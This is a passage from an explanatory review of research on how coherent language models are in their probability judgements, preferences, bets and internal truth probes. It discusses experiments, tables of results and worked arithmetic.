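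Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as a failure if it allowed a guaranteed profit of at least one cent. The table gives the failure rates of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, for five of the relations. It also shows how strongly the average profit correlated across all the models with forecasting error, measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

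| Relation | What coherence requires | o1-mini's failures (markets / news) | Correlation with error (markets / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P sum to 1 | 58% / 52% | .60 / −.36 |
| Paraphrase | the same probability for both wordings | 56% / 53% | .57 / .13 |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 27% / 18% | .51 / .21 |
| And/or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65% / 57% | .20 / .02 |
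| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% / 66% | .92 / .71 |

The model failed less often where coherence only sets a limit on a probability, as when one statement implies another, than where it requires an exact equality. It failed about as often on paraphrases as on negations, so negation itself was probably not the main difficulty.

Picking could explain failure rates like these. If a model's token probabilities were coherent, but the forecasts it sampled for a question near 50% had a standard deviation of 12 points, two forecasts for the same question would differ by more than ten points about 56% of the time. This matches o1-mini's failure rate on paraphrases. Researchers would need to average repeated forecasts to tell the two explanations apart. Under either explanation, the inconsistency affects a user who asks for only one forecast.

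Across all ten relations combined, models with less coherent forecasts also made less accurate ones, with correlations of .62 on the market questions and .49 on the news questions. Error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with forecasting error at .55 and .38, so coherence predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than general ability did. However, Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of models, and they point out that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate.

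They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more coherent. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, adjusted the forecasts to the coherent prices a trader would move them to, and kept the new price for the original question. The forecasts became more coherent on the relations between questions that the system used, but neither their coherence on other relations nor their accuracy reliably improved.

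This is compatible with a theorem that Zhu and Griffiths cite, which says that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth, because the theorem is about the set as a whole. In Goldstein's example, replacing .3, .4 and .3 with .167, .267 and .433 lowers the total squared error by .053 whatever happens. If A is true, .167 is a worse answer for A than .3 was, but the other two answers improve by more than enough to make up for it. A system that keeps only one of the revised answers therefore isn't guaranteed to improve.

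### Reasoning through something hidden

The hardest test so far for current models comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*. In one of his items, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the only evidence of which is its record of past reports. The model has to infer whether one source, the Gazette, is careful. The law of total probability then connects five answers:

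P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes, given careful) + P(careless) × P(closes, given careless)

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer for P(closes) with the value computed from its other four answers. With the correct figures, both are .307 (.258 × .114 + .742 × .374). Other items involved a faulty pump with three possible causes, or a claim with several parts that different sources had reported on. Some items gave every number, while others used phrases such as "most sources are careful".

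The residual is the difference between the direct answer and the computed one. He measured it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Because wording can change an answer, he asked some questions in three wordings and estimated the "persistent residual", which is what remains after removing the variation between wordings. It can be larger than the average residual because it gives more weight to large errors.

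| Model | Average residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
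| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

On simple sums, such as whether the probabilities for "careful" and "careless" add up to 1, all seven models had a median error of at most .02. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also nearly obeyed the law of total probability, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The other five had larger gaps, and for three of them (DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku) a sizeable part of the gap remained when the wording changed.

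Errors were small on items that gave every number and required only a calculation, with average residuals of at most 0.055. Vague wording alone didn't cause large errors either. On the verbal form of the pump items, Gemini and Haiku had residuals of only 0.075 and 0.110. When the claim had several parts and the evidence was verbal, their residuals rose to 0.64 and 0.80.

Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the computed ones, and Gemini's tended to be lower. But for both models, most of the persistent error varied from item to item, so a single correction could not remove it.

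GLM and Gemini have the same average residual. Potash concludes that GLM's answers are mostly unstable, so averaging several of them would help, while Gemini's judgements are inconsistent in a way that asking again won't fix. He may be right, but the estimates come from only 57 items, and the two models' intervals overlap considerably.

### More reasoning, or smaller steps

The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, and DeepSeek, which wrote by far the most, came third. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Wordings that led to longer reasoning produced neither more nor less coherent probabilities, with correlations between −.08 and +.13 that chance could explain. This suggests that somewhat longer reasoning on the same question doesn't help, but not that reasoning is useless, because every model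 in the test reasoned before answering.

Another possible remedy is to break a question into steps and compute the answer from the parts. The computed answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Using the computed answer lowered the average error for three models (Gemini, GPT and Grok), by no more than 0.07 log-odds.

One reason is that a computed answer depends on at least four other answers, each with its own error. When DeepSeek's two answers disagreed by more than 0.5, its direct answer was off by 0.75 on average and the computed one by 1.09. DeepSeek's largest errors were in its probabilities for the hidden variable. Gemini's direct answer was less accurate than its computed one, with errors of 1.68 and 1.25. Nobody could tell which answer to trust without knowing the correct one or having tested the model before.

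On the verbal items, the models were also no more accurate on the steps than on the whole problem. Averaged over the seven models, the direct answers, the computed answers and the steps all had errors between 0.63 and 0.72. Potash measured error against the hidden numbers that generated the items, and he notes that it therefore partly reflects how a model converts words like "usually" into numbers. A model that converts "usually" to 90% when the hidden figure is 70% can make the same mistake in every answer and still be perfectly coherent.

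Disagreement is still a useful warning of error, and it can be detected without knowing the right answer. In every model, answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations of .40 to .62. This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more.

### When averages can't settle the cause

Persistent residuals seem to show that the token probabilities conflict, because asking again doesn't remove them. However, averaging removes the effects of picking only from relations that add and subtract probabilities, like the sums that Zhu and Griffiths used. The law of total probability also multiplies them. Suppose a model is evenly split between two coherent hypotheses about a hidden variable Z and a claim X:

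| | Z | X, given Z | X, given not-Z | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Average | 50% | 70% | 10% | 46% |

The averages violate the law even though each hypothesis satisfies it, because .5 × 70% + .5 × 10% is 40%, not 46%. If the model drew a hypothesis at random for each answer, Potash's residual would average about 0.2 no matter how often he repeated the questions. The gap would close if the model gave more weight to hypothesis 1 when told that Z is true, since that hypothesis makes Z more likely. The model would then state 82% on average for X given Z. The conditional relation that Paleka and colleagues tested can fail in the same way.

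Random picking probably explains little of Gemini's persistent residual of 0.28. In the example, the residual would vary between draws with a standard deviation of about 1.6, but Gemini's varied between wordings by only 0.50. Random picking could still be the main cause if a few items varied far more than the rest.

*From Drift to Coherence* avoids the difficulty by measuring token probabilities directly. It tests the martingale property, which holds if a model's own earlier answers don't change its probabilities on average. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its average token probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The average covers all the earlier answers the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities, so chance in sampling can't explain the drift.

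The unusual instruction to keep answering may explain part of the drift. On one set of questions, the probabilities in these runs settled into a stable pattern in which the most frequent answer was right only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered the plain question once. Adding five ordinary answers to the prompt beforehand brought accuracy back to 78% and reduced the drift.

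## How coherent are the choices that models make?

A model that picks a flight or a supplier for its user may never state a probability, but its choices can still conflict with one another. Economists have tested people's choices for such conflicts for decades. The question "Which do you prefer?" has no right answer, so the tests check whether any one ranking of the options fits all the answers.

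### Four axioms as prompts

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated the four best-known axioms of rational choice in the 1940s. The axioms apply to preferences among lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. An agent that satisfies all four acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and always picked the lottery with the highest average utility. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) turned each axiom into prompts.

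| Axiom | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Offer $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then swap the order; the choice should stay the same |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Compare every pair among three acts, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs a life, and a silence that costs a life |
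| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Offer a sure $20 or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, for p from 0 to 100; the choice should switch only once |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third option doesn't reverse the preference | Offer $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of each with a 33% chance of $10 |

The improvement with reasoning held across model families and sizes. Reasoning made a similar difference when models chose between a gamble and a sure payment. Without reasoning, some models accepted the gamble about equally often whether its average payoff was higher or lower than the sure payment, but with reasoning they switched sharply near the point where the two were equal.

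Part of this improvement is better arithmetic. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, so there is a correct answer. The lottery in the continuity test is worth 10 + 20 × p/100 dollars on average, where p is the percentage chance of $30, so it beats the sure $20 once p exceeds 50. A model that calculates correctly passes whether or not it has preferences of its own. The continuity test can detect a model that stops choosing the lottery as the chance of $30 rises, but it can't detect a violation of continuity itself because, as *Revealed Rationality* notes, no finite set of choices can violate that axiom.

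A model can also reason about the test. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote at length about whether the expected answer was "Indifferent", since an AI can't receive money, and then chose the $30.

### Choosing within a budget

Another tradition in economics, revealed preference, infers what people prefer from what they buy. Suppose someone has $10 for apples and oranges on each of two days.

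| | Apple | Orange | Bundle chosen | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $8 |

On Monday this person could have bought Tuesday's bundle and kept $2, so they reveal that they prefer Monday's bundle. On Tuesday they reveal the opposite. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out this and longer loops. If a chain of such comparisons leads from bundle x to bundle y, then x must have cost at least as much as y when the person chose y.

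Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function makes every chosen bundle the best affordable one. His theorem also supplies a way to check. For each choice t, one looks for a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of choices s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices)

In the example, both brackets are 8 − 10 = −2, so one inequality requires Monday's bundle to have the higher utility and the other requires Tuesday's to. No numbers satisfy both. The efficiency index (CCEI) from the budget experiments described earlier is .80, because the rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget each time. A trader could buy each bundle for $8 on one day and sell it to this person for $10 on the other, making $4 on sales of $20.

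Chen and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-3.5 in 2023, with choices about risk, time, sharing and food. The average index was above .997 in each of the four areas. *Revealed Rationality* accepts that the test was strong enough for Chen and colleagues' purposes but notes that it used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

A test with few budgets is weak because careless choices often pass it. Someone who divided the $10 at random on both days would contradict themselves only if they spent less than a third on apples on Monday and less than a third on oranges on Tuesday, which happens one time in nine. With more budgets, more pairs of choices can conflict, so a random chooser soon fails. Using only two goods is a separate limitation, because any violation of GARP then includes two choices that contradict each other directly. The test therefore can't detect a model whose choices conflict only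 in loops of three or more. Simple rules also score well. A model that always spent half its budget on each good would score a perfect 1, since its choices maximise the product of the two quantities.

### Preferences in a single token

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) examined the token probabilities behind models' choices. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. One option might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. The model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately.

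Buchanan and Foster use a mathematical equivalence between the softmax and a model of human choice that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s. Sampling from a softmax is the same as adding a particular kind of random noise to each logit, in proportion to the temperature, and picking the highest total. In McFadden's model, the noise is added to utilities, which economists have to infer. In language models, the logits play the role of utilities, and Buchanan and Foster could read them directly from seven open-weight models. For the five commercial models, they estimated the probabilities, mostly from repeated answers.

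The equivalence doesn't make a model rational. Within a single prompt, the logits of "A" and "B" always form a ranking, because any two numbers do. Transitivity can fail only across prompts, for example if the model chooses a over b in one prompt, b over c in another, and c over a in a third.

Many models also favour a label or a position regardless of what it stands for. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster asked each question with the options in both orders and halved the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose the logit for "A" is 3 higher than the logit for "B" when A is the cautious portfolio, and 1 higher when A is the bold one. Greedy decoding would answer "A" both times, but the model's preference for the cautious portfolio is (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, and its bias towards "A" is (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.

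| Model | Label symmetry | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .836 | .994 | .920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .797 | .986 | .327 |
| Qwen3-14B | .001 | .983 | .322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .000 | .968 | .122 |
| GPT-4o | .009 | 1.000 | .301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .000 | 1.000 | .503 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .072 | .857 | .498 |

The transitivity score is the share of chains in which a model that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Choosing by coin flip would score .5. Buchanan and Foster's text reports scores from .957 to 1.000, which is correct for eleven of the models, but their table lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at .857. Every model always preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk.

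Label symmetry is 1 if a model gives "A" and "B" equal probability when both stand for the same portfolio. Llama 3.1 8B splits the probability about 58 to 42, while Qwen3-14B gives one label about 99.95%. Buchanan and Foster write that the preference for one label appears only when the portfolios are identical, and they see no economic consequence in it because either answer leads to the same portfolio.

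Their estimates make the second claim hard to accept for Qwen3-14B. Its lean is at least 7 logits, while one extra percentage point of return is worth only about 0.6 logits. If the lean stayed the same when the portfolios differed, it would outweigh roughly 12 points of return, on menus where returns run from 2% to 18%. To be harmless, the lean would have to shrink quickly as the portfolios diverged.

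The last column concerns a third portfolio that is worse than both originals. Adding it should leave the odds between the originals unchanged. Gemma 4's score of .122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, and Llama's .920 to a factor of about 1.2. If a model's probabilities came from a set of rankings, as Goldstein assumes, and every ranking put the worst portfolio last, then removing that portfolio would not change the odds between the other two. Gemma 4's token probabilities with and without the third portfolio therefore conflict, and the way answers are picked can't explain this failure.

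### Hundreds of outcomes in pairs

Portfolios differ in only two numbers, so a model can rank them with little more than a rule about risk. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can rank very different things. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer.

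They then fitted a random utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1, the other option has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If one set of averages and variances predicts the choices well, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

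The fit improved with model size. Larger models also chose more decisively, and in the largest, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

To allow for framing effects, these tests ask each question with the options in both orders and pool the answers. One objection is that a model that always answered "A" would then appear to choose each outcome half the time, as an indifferent model might. Tak and colleagues found a similar case in a version of Olmo 3 trained to answer without reasoning. It seemed indifferent between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, but it was mostly following the order of the options.

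Pooling can't explain the low rate of cycles in the largest models, though, because position bias makes a model look less transitive by this measure. If all three pooled preferences were 50%, independent draws from them would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Position bias may still explain part of the trend across model sizes. If small models follow option order more, their pooled preferences will be closer to 50%, so they will look less decisive and more cyclic even if their underlying rankings are just as orderly.

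A defender of pooling could reply that following option order reflects indifference when the model isn't allowed to answer "neither". This is plausible for outcomes that are nearly equal in value, but it can make indifference intransitive. Suppose x is 2 logits better than y, y is 2 logits better than z, and the model's bias towards the first option is 3 logits. With greedy decoding, the model follows option order for x against y and for y against z, but picks x over z in both orders. It then seems indifferent between x and y and between y and z, yet prefers x to z. A count of strict cycles would miss this failure of transitivity.

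Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim that models have emergent values by using finer distinctions between outcomes. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making seven-step ladders. They kept only the ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, put in the intended order. They then compared every step with 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times and listing each option first in half of them. A coherent model should choose a better version of a good outcome over an alternative at least as often as it chooses the original.

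| Ladders whose win rate never falls | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made all three models more coherent, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one with or without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of models' values. They acknowledge that their measure is strict, because one small dip is enough to fail a ladder. A dip from 50% to 48% would count, even though it isn't a reversed preference. If each of the six steps up had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 39% of ladders would fail.

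The two results are compatible because three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, so a little inconsistency rarely produces a cycle. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close enough in value for small errors to show up in the model's choices.

### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for rankings among considerations that are hard to compare. They gave five models, all without reasoning, short descriptions of acts that each violate one of seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's bodies. The models chose which act was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The researchers took the probabilities from the first token, "1" or "2".

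In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices in every pair fit a single ranking. This is far more than chance would produce, since deciding all 21 pairs of seven options by coin flip would yield a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But only 8 sets had a probability of at least 90% for the higher-ranked option in every pair.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of rankings could have produced the probabilities. Goldstein makes this assumption about preferences, and it implies the limit on pairwise probabilities explained earlier. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, and in the other 47 the token probabilities themselves were incoherent.

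Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the cycles in it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst wrong before the reversal and as the second least bad after it. Order can also create a false ranking. If every pair lists the principles in the same sequence, a model that always answers "1" will appear to rank them in that sequence with perfect consistency, and in the reverse sequence when the pairs are swapped.

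When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people rank them. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on the averages, although it had failed on every separate set. Averaging may still recover a real tendency, such as a general concern about physical harm, but the average doesn't describe any choice a user would see. The same caution applies to Mazeika and colleagues' pooled preferences, though they pool only over the wording and order of each comparison, not over different outcomes.

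### Why cycles are rare when order matters so much

Transitivity and insensitivity to wording are separate requirements. A model could rank three holidays as beach, city, mountains when a question lists prices first, and as mountains, city, beach when it lists activities first. Each ranking is transitive, so a transitivity test that keeps the wording fixed would miss the inconsistency. The tests that swap the order of the options and average the results remove the effect of order before checking for cycles.

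Goldstein's argument predicts cycles only when a model's possible rankings disagree in a particular way, which happens one time in sixteen if nothing is known about the rankings. Buchanan and Foster count only chains, where the model prefers a to b and b to c. Among these, the corresponding rate is one in six, which gives a transitivity score of about .83. All twelve models scored higher, most of them much higher.

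Such cycles are especially unlikely in the portfolio task. Under the utility formula that Buchanan and Foster fit, the preference between any two portfolios reverses at most once as risk aversion increases. If a model is uncertain only about how risk-averse to be, its more probable choice in each pair is therefore the one that its median level of risk aversion recommends. Choices based on a single level can't form a cycle, so the few cycles that Buchanan and Foster found must have another source, such as a misjudged pair of numbers or an effect of wording that swapping didn't remove.

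Moral principles are harder to rank, and 24 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets contained a cycle. Goldstein's mechanism could account for at most 8 of these, because GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek together had five sets with cycles, and the other three models had only three sets that passed the mixture test. So the token probabilities already conflicted in at least 16 of the 24 sets.

Random picking may matter even less for the strongest models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, using only those where neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, which suggests that they put nearly all the probability on one answer to each question. Models trained further on narrow tasks often contradicted themselves.

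A low rate of cycles doesn't protect a model from exploitation. *Revealed Rationality* reports Dutch books and money pumps against language models from Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who also proposed correcting the outputs afterwards. A money pump earns only what the model will pay for each swap, which may be very little if the options are nearly equal in value. A trader who chooses the order of the options may not need a cycle. If a model strongly favours the first option, the trader can list a slightly worse portfolio first, collect a fee for the swap, and repeat. Averaging over option order would hide this weakness, because in a real trade the model sees the options in only one order.

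### Bets that don't match beliefs

A model could have coherent probabilities and transitive preferences and still fail to combine them when it chooses. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a counterpart to Afriat's theorem that gives conditions under which one set of beliefs and one utility function explain all of an agent's investments. According to *Revealed Rationality*, no one appears to have tested language models against these conditions.

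Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, took a more direct approach with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first tested how the models revise beliefs. A model saw some of a patient's measurements and gave a probability of diabetes, read from its token probabilities, then saw the rest and gave a new one. It also gave the probability of the new measurements if the patient had diabetes and if not. Suppose the first probability is 30% and the other two are 60% and 20%. Bayes' theorem then requires a new probability of

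(.6 × .3) ÷ (.6 × .3 + .2 × .7) = .18 ÷ .32, or about 56%

The models' answers were often far from the required figure, with a typical gap (the square root of the average squared difference) of about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this gap may come from the other two answers, since few people could say how probable a particular set of blood measurements is either. A second result doesn't depend on those answers. For every model except GPT-4o, the revised probability predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the original one, even though the model had more information.

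For the betting test, Pal and colleagues asked models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them the market's probability and asked them to bet. If a model gives "yes" a 70% probability, and a ticket that pays $1 for "yes" costs 60 cents, the model should bet on "yes". To maximise its average winnings, it should stake everything. To maximise the average logarithm of its wealth, it should stake (.7 − .6) ÷ (1 − .6), or 25% of it. Most models could work out such bets for a coin toss.

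On the real questions, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side that its own probability favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Each model's choice of side under one goal correlated 85% to 90% with its choice under the other, so the choices were not random. Pal and colleagues infer that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with the models' beliefs.

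The market's probability complicates this inference, because a model states its belief before seeing it and might sensibly revise that belief afterwards. A model that moved from 70% to 65% should still bet on "yes", but one that adopted the market's 60% would have no reason to prefer either side. The prompt may encourage models to adopt the market's figure by describing the market as fair, although it also tells them to follow their own beliefs. Asking for the model's probability again after showing it the market's would help tell whether the model changed its belief or failed to act on it.

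Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should keep an answer more often when it is more confident in it. On a scale from −1 to 1 for this kind of consistency, GPT-4o scored .84 and Llama 3.1 8B scored .04. On one set of factual questions, Llama was more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it was.

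Acting on beliefs is also different from having coherent beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent can sincerely hold probabilities that break the axioms and still act on them. The buyer of the two weather tickets in the first Dutch book example does this.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a later paper, tests which measure of belief best predicts a model's decisions when they depend on a single unknown fact. It finds, however, that the probabilities models write out are relatively good measures, especially for highly capable models. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so part of the mismatch they found may be specific to weaker systems.

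## Are beliefs inside the model more coherent than its answers?

A model's network could contain a coherent record of what is true even if the model's answers are incoherent, just as people sometimes misreport what they think. Several research groups have looked for such a record in a model's internal vectors, called activations.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations for a sentence and returns the probability that the sentence is true. It has no access to the words themselves. Researchers usually take the activation at the sentence's last token, which can carry information from all the earlier ones, and they take it from one of the network's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average activation and then compute

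P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w · h))

where h is the remaining activation and w is a list of weights of the same length, which the probe learns from sentences labelled true or false. With only two numbers, w = (2, −1) and h = (1.5, 2) would give w · h = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 2 = 1, and so a probability of .73. Researchers call w a truth direction, because moving the activation that way raises the probability.

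The probe picks up information about truth that is in the trained model, rather than learning it only from the labels. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by also training probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives .5. The probes scored 1.0 on the real network and .50 to .58 on the random one.

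### A method that asks for coherence

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without any labels. They wrote each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. If p⁺ is the probe's value for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its value for the "No" version, training minimises the average of

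loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises values that don't sum to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output .5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence. Values of .5 and .5 have a loss of .25, values of .9 and .2 have a loss of .05, and only values of 1 and 0 have no loss.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was correct on 71.2% of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't.

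These results are evidence that the activations carry information about the right answers. The coherence of the probe's values is not evidence that the model has similarly coherent beliefs, because the probe is trained with a loss that penalizes incoherence. To answer a question, Burns and colleagues also average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which guarantees that the final values for "Yes" and "No" sum to 1. If the probe gave .9 to "Yes" and .8 to "No", for example, the final values would be .55 and .45.

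Many features other than truth satisfy the loss. For example, a probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a statement would give opposite values to most statements and their negations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since a probe with a perfect score would keep it if 1 and 0 were swapped throughout. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test questions and reported the more accurate one.

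### What happens with negated sentences

Probes trained on labels have no coherence requirement in their loss, so negation is a fairer test for them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) describe running this test in an earlier paper. They took a probe that other researchers had trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and tested it on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probe had some training on other negated sentences. The probe of Burns and colleagues was also unreliable on sentences reworded with negations.

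Later work has partly overturned this result. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that the inconsistency was in the weaker models rather than in the probes. However, they count any AUROC above .5 as a success, which is a lenient standard.

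Results also depend on which layer is probed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked almost every falsehood above almost every truth. These layers may represent only whether the city and the country belong together, which would make "Paris is not in France" look true. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on negated sentences too. At layer 12, the signal for truth and the signal that reverses when a sentence is negated were about equally strong. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so their two failures with that model may be due to the layer.

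The success with negation doesn't extend to every statement a model can judge correctly. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." For these and for arithmetic, a truth direction appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simpler tasks worked poorly.

None of this shows that the probes' probabilities are coherent. AUROC depends only on which sentences score higher. A probe that gave 0.9 to every truth and 0.8 to every falsehood would have a perfect AUROC, but the probabilities it gave a statement and that statement's negation would sum to 1.7. A probe that gives nearly 1 to every truth and nearly 0 to every falsehood is coherent about those sentences because it is accurate. Testing the coherence of degrees of belief therefore requires questions whose answers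 are uncertain.

### Recovering the probabilities of dice rolls

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) questioned Gemma-2-9b-instruct on 1,728 dice events, such as rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and on the complement of each, such as rolling any other number. For every question they saved the embedding, which in this study is the vector at the last token just before the model computes its logits.

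They then trained a separate network in two alternating steps. In one, an encoder compresses the embedding into ten numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding from them. In the other, they flip the sign of the first number, keep the other nine, and train the decoder to produce the embedding of the complementary question. Zhu and colleagues read the first number, after rescaling, as the log-odds of the event. Flipping the sign of log-odds always gives two probabilities that sum to 1. For example, log-odds of 1 correspond to a probability of .73, and log-odds of −1 to .27.

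The encoder processes the two questions separately, so the recovered probabilities can still add up to something other than 1 if it doesn't give the questions exactly opposite numbers. The table shows the results on 480 new events.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Correlation with the true probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's written answers | .137 | .73 | .093 |
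| Written answers, each divided by the pair's sum | .002 | .71 | .101 |
| Embeddings, with the sign flip | .038 | .73 | .101 |
| Embeddings, without the sign flip | .346 | .72 | .114 |
| Linear probe trained on the true probabilities | .854 | −.13 | .465 |

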